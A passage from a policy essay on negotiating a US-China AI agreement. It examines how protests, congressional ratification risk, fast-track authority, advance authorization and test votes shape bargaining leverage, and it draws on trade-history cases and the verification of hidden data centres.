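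Street protests are harder to dismiss. Wallace and Weiss collected data on 377 anti-Japanese protests in 208 Chinese cities. They argue that any explanation of the protests must include both local people's willingness to protest and local officials' fear of unrest. Such protests would be partly spontaneous and partly under official control, so a foreign diplomat would have to guess how hard they would be to stop.

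Another weakness of the comparison between 1999 and 2001 is that bombing an embassy is a more serious provocation than a mid-air collision, so American officials might have judged the crises differently regardless of the protests. The two cases are reasonable evidence that protests affect how foreigners judge Chinese resolve. But the United States expressed regret in both, so they provide little evidence about whether protests win China better terms.

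This tactic would not suit an AI agreement well. American inspectors entering Chinese data centres might provoke nationalist anger, but a limit on training runs probably would not cause protests. The Chinese government has also never allowed protests over Taiwan, the issue nationalists care about most, so it seems unwilling to risk them when feelings are strongest. It could instead pass a law against foreign inspections, as Iran's parliament did in 2020, but American officials would treat the law as Xi's own policy.

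### What the tactic could cost

Chinese officials already have a reason to doubt American warnings about Congress. In 2025 the White House helped Nvidia get the Gain AI Act removed from the defence bill. A president who could do that may not be convincing when he says Congress limits what he can agree to. If China caught him exaggerating about chips, it would probably also doubt a true warning about inspections.

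Exaggerating domestic opposition also hides information that both sides need. Putnam warns that negotiators who misrepresent what would pass at home may miss package deals that would benefit everyone. In an AI agreement, senators might object to any foreigner in an American data centre, or only to one who could copy a model. Technical safeguards might satisfy the second objection, but a negotiator who insisted that Congress opposed all inspections would not learn whether they could.

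The other side may also ask for compensation in case Congress rejects the deal. China could ask for some chips before inspections began, or for the United States to limit its own AI training first. An American negotiator who had spent months describing Congress as hostile would find it hard to reply that Congress was sure to ratify the deal.

A president's own speeches can turn an exaggerated constraint into a real one. Suppose he tells voters that Chinese inspectors would be spies, hoping to negotiate weaker inspections at home. If he later needs some inspections to reach an agreement, his opponents can quote him against it. But Putnam pointed out that a leader who quietly prepares senators for a compromise will find it harder to look immovable abroad.

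Delay may matter more for AI than it did for nuclear testing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become harder to find as dangerous capabilities require less computing power. Satellites can reliably spot sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Suppose a forbidden training run needs a 40-megawatt site today and the requirement halves each year. After two years of negotiation, the run would need only 10 megawatts, and after three it would need 5, at a site that satellites might miss.

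Public records of AI chips have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which located the data centres holding only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it focused on large sites. Epoch AI could name the companies that owned 15.7 million of the chips, but between hundreds of thousands and a few million have no known owner. If governments began tracking new chips soon, fewer could end up with an unknown location or owner.

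Some delays could improve verification. After 1963, scientists became much better at distinguishing underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, and devices that check what AI chips are doing could make similar progress in the next few years. A government may get a more reliable agreement if it uses a delay to develop those devices. It gets no such benefit from delaying to improve its bargaining position, and both countries keep building more powerful models in the meantime.

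### Whose reputation suffers

If Congress rejected an AI agreement, China might distrust the president who had signed it, or it might distrust the United States. Putnam called this an open empirical question in 1988. The answer affects how long the distrust lasts, since a new president can escape a predecessor's bad reputation more easily than the country's.

In *Trust and Cooperation through Agent-Specific Punishments* (2000), Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith modelled what happens if other countries blame the leader. Those countries stop cooperating with a leader who cheats but start again once someone else takes office. This gives voters a reason to remove a cheating leader, so leaders who are easy to remove have more reason to keep their promises. By that reasoning, an elected president's promises should be more credible than a dictator's. But the model concerns leaders who choose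 to break a promise, and voters might not blame a president whom Congress had overruled.

In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018), Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth used survey experiments, one of which described a conflict between the United States and China, to test whether reputations attach to countries or leaders. They found large effects on countries' reputations and moderate effects on leaders' reputations. Leaders' reputations mattered more when they had more influence over the decision. The experiments measured reputations for standing firm, not for keeping promises, and the participants were not diplomats. If the finding carries over, a rejection by Congress would mostly harm the country's reputation, because the president did not make the decision.

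The American Selling Price affair supports this. Lyndon Johnson's administration made the promise that Congress refused to carry out. Yet when Richard Nixon wanted new trade talks, other governments would not begin without assurances about how Congress would treat the result, evidently because they had concluded that the problem would outlast Johnson.

### Fast-track approval

For certain chemicals and a few other goods, the American Selling Price system based the customs duty on the price of a competing American product, which was usually higher than the price of the import. If a foreign dye cost $1 and the American equivalent cost $2, a 40 percent duty came to 80 cents instead of 40.

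When American negotiators agreed in the Kennedy Round to abolish this system, Congress had authorised President Johnson only to reduce tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA) and the Role of Congress in Trade Policy* recounts that Congress passed a resolution in 1966 telling the administration not to make commitments on other trade barriers. Johnson ignored the resolution, and Congress refused to change the law. A witness later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the refusal had "upset the balance" of the deal, according to openparliament.ca (2013).

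Congress let the president's authority to cut tariffs lapse in 1967 and spent seven years debating what to do. The Trade Act of 1974 then introduced fast track, under which Congress would vote on a trade agreement within a fixed time and without amendments. In return, the president had to consult the relevant committees during the talks and give Congress 90 days' notice before signing. Ten members of Congress could join the American delegation as advisers, somewhat like the later Senate observers in arms talks.

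Fast track reduces the risk of rejection, but it can either increase or decrease leverage. In the earlier numerical example, B gets 30 points without an agreement and 18 if A's legislature rejects a signed one. Suppose A's legislature will accept no fewer than 60 points and B sees a 40 percent chance of rejection. B will then give A at most 62 points, so the midpoint of the possible deals is 61. The table shows what happens if fast track cuts the risk to 10 percent.

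| Procedure | Least A's legislature accepts | Most B will give | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote, 40% risk | 60 | 62 | 61 |
| Fast track, 10% risk, equally strict legislature | 60 | 68.7 | 64.3 |
| Fast track, 10% risk, easier approval | 50 | 68.7 | 59.3 |

A gains if fast track only makes approval more predictable, because B no longer needs compensation for the risk. But a time limit on debate also prevents a filibuster, so an agreement can pass the Senate with fewer votes. If this lowers A's minimum below about 53 points, B knows that a deal giving A less can pass, and A ends up with worse terms than before.

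In *Fast-Track Authority and International Trade Negotiations*, Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi (2012) found signs that legislators understand this. Members from exporting districts generally want trade agreements, but the economists' model predicts that some will vote against fast track anyway. Without it, foreign governments must in effect bargain with a more protectionist majority in Congress, and may have to offer more. The votes since 1974 fit the model. In an earlier VoxEU article, the same economists warned that partners might refuse to negotiate without fast track. Chile finished its trade agreement with the United States only in 2003, after Congress had renewed fast track, which the president had lacked for eight years.

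The guarantee also has limits. Beth (1997), in *Fast Track for Trade Agreements*, explains that the procedure consists of rules that each house adopts for itself. A house can therefore change them. In April 2008 the House of Representatives suspended the deadline for voting on an agreement with Colombia. Congress approved the agreement in October 2011, six months after Colombia had agreed to a plan to protect trade unionists. The delay may have strengthened the American position, but it held up the agreement for both countries for three and a half years and broke a procedural promise on which Colombia had relied.

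Congress can also keep some leverage by attaching instructions to fast track. When it extended the procedure in 1991, it gave the administration strong directives and threatened to withdraw fast track if negotiators ignored them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fast-Track Legislative Procedures for Trade Agreements*. A fast-track law for AI could promise a vote only on agreements that included inspections of Chinese data centres. Congress would first have to pass that law, which would take time and let opponents try to stop the talks before they started.

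### Permission before the talks

Congress can remove the later vote by setting limits in advance. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 let the president cut tariffs within a fixed range and put the cuts into effect by proclamation. Congress renewed this power 11 times before 1962, when it granted new authority for five years. If the president stayed within the range, foreign governments did not have to worry that Congress would reject the agreement.

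An AI law could work in the same way. Congress might let the president license a certain number of advanced chips for monitored Chinese data centres, or admit foreign inspectors to American sites up to ten times a year. China would then know that the president could keep such a commitment, but it could also read the law and ask for the maximum. If Congress authorised ten inspections, an American negotiator could not claim that Congress would accept only six.

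The limit would still give the American negotiator some leverage, because he could truthfully refuse an eleventh visit. Congress would have to choose the number carefully, because a generous limit would give away most of the leverage and a strict one might leave too little room for a deal. The limit would also work only if the president respected it. In the Kennedy Round, other governments accepted a promise from President Johnson that Congress had never authorized him to make.

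### A test vote

Putnam suggested that a negotiator could submit a trial agreement to the legislature to prove that it would fail. A failed vote would be the most convincing evidence of a constraint, but it could also persuade the other side that no agreement would pass. A nonbinding resolution during the talks is a less drastic option.

The Senate held such a vote on climate change. In July 1997 it resolved by 95 votes to none that the United States should not sign a treaty limiting its emissions unless developing countries accepted limits in the same period. The vote showed other governments that a treaty without such limits would fail in the Senate. China and other developing countries still refused, because they did not think the American signature was worth accepting limits. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 bound only developed countries, and President Bill Clinton's administration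 signed it but never sent it to the Senate.

A similar resolution on AI would be more useful if it also named terms that senators would approve. If 70 senators voted for a training limit with surprise inspections and against one without them, China would know that an agreement could pass and what terms it would have to accept. The vote would make rejection less likely, though senators could still change their minds before the treaty reached them. It would also stop the American negotiator from claiming that the Senate required more than those terms.
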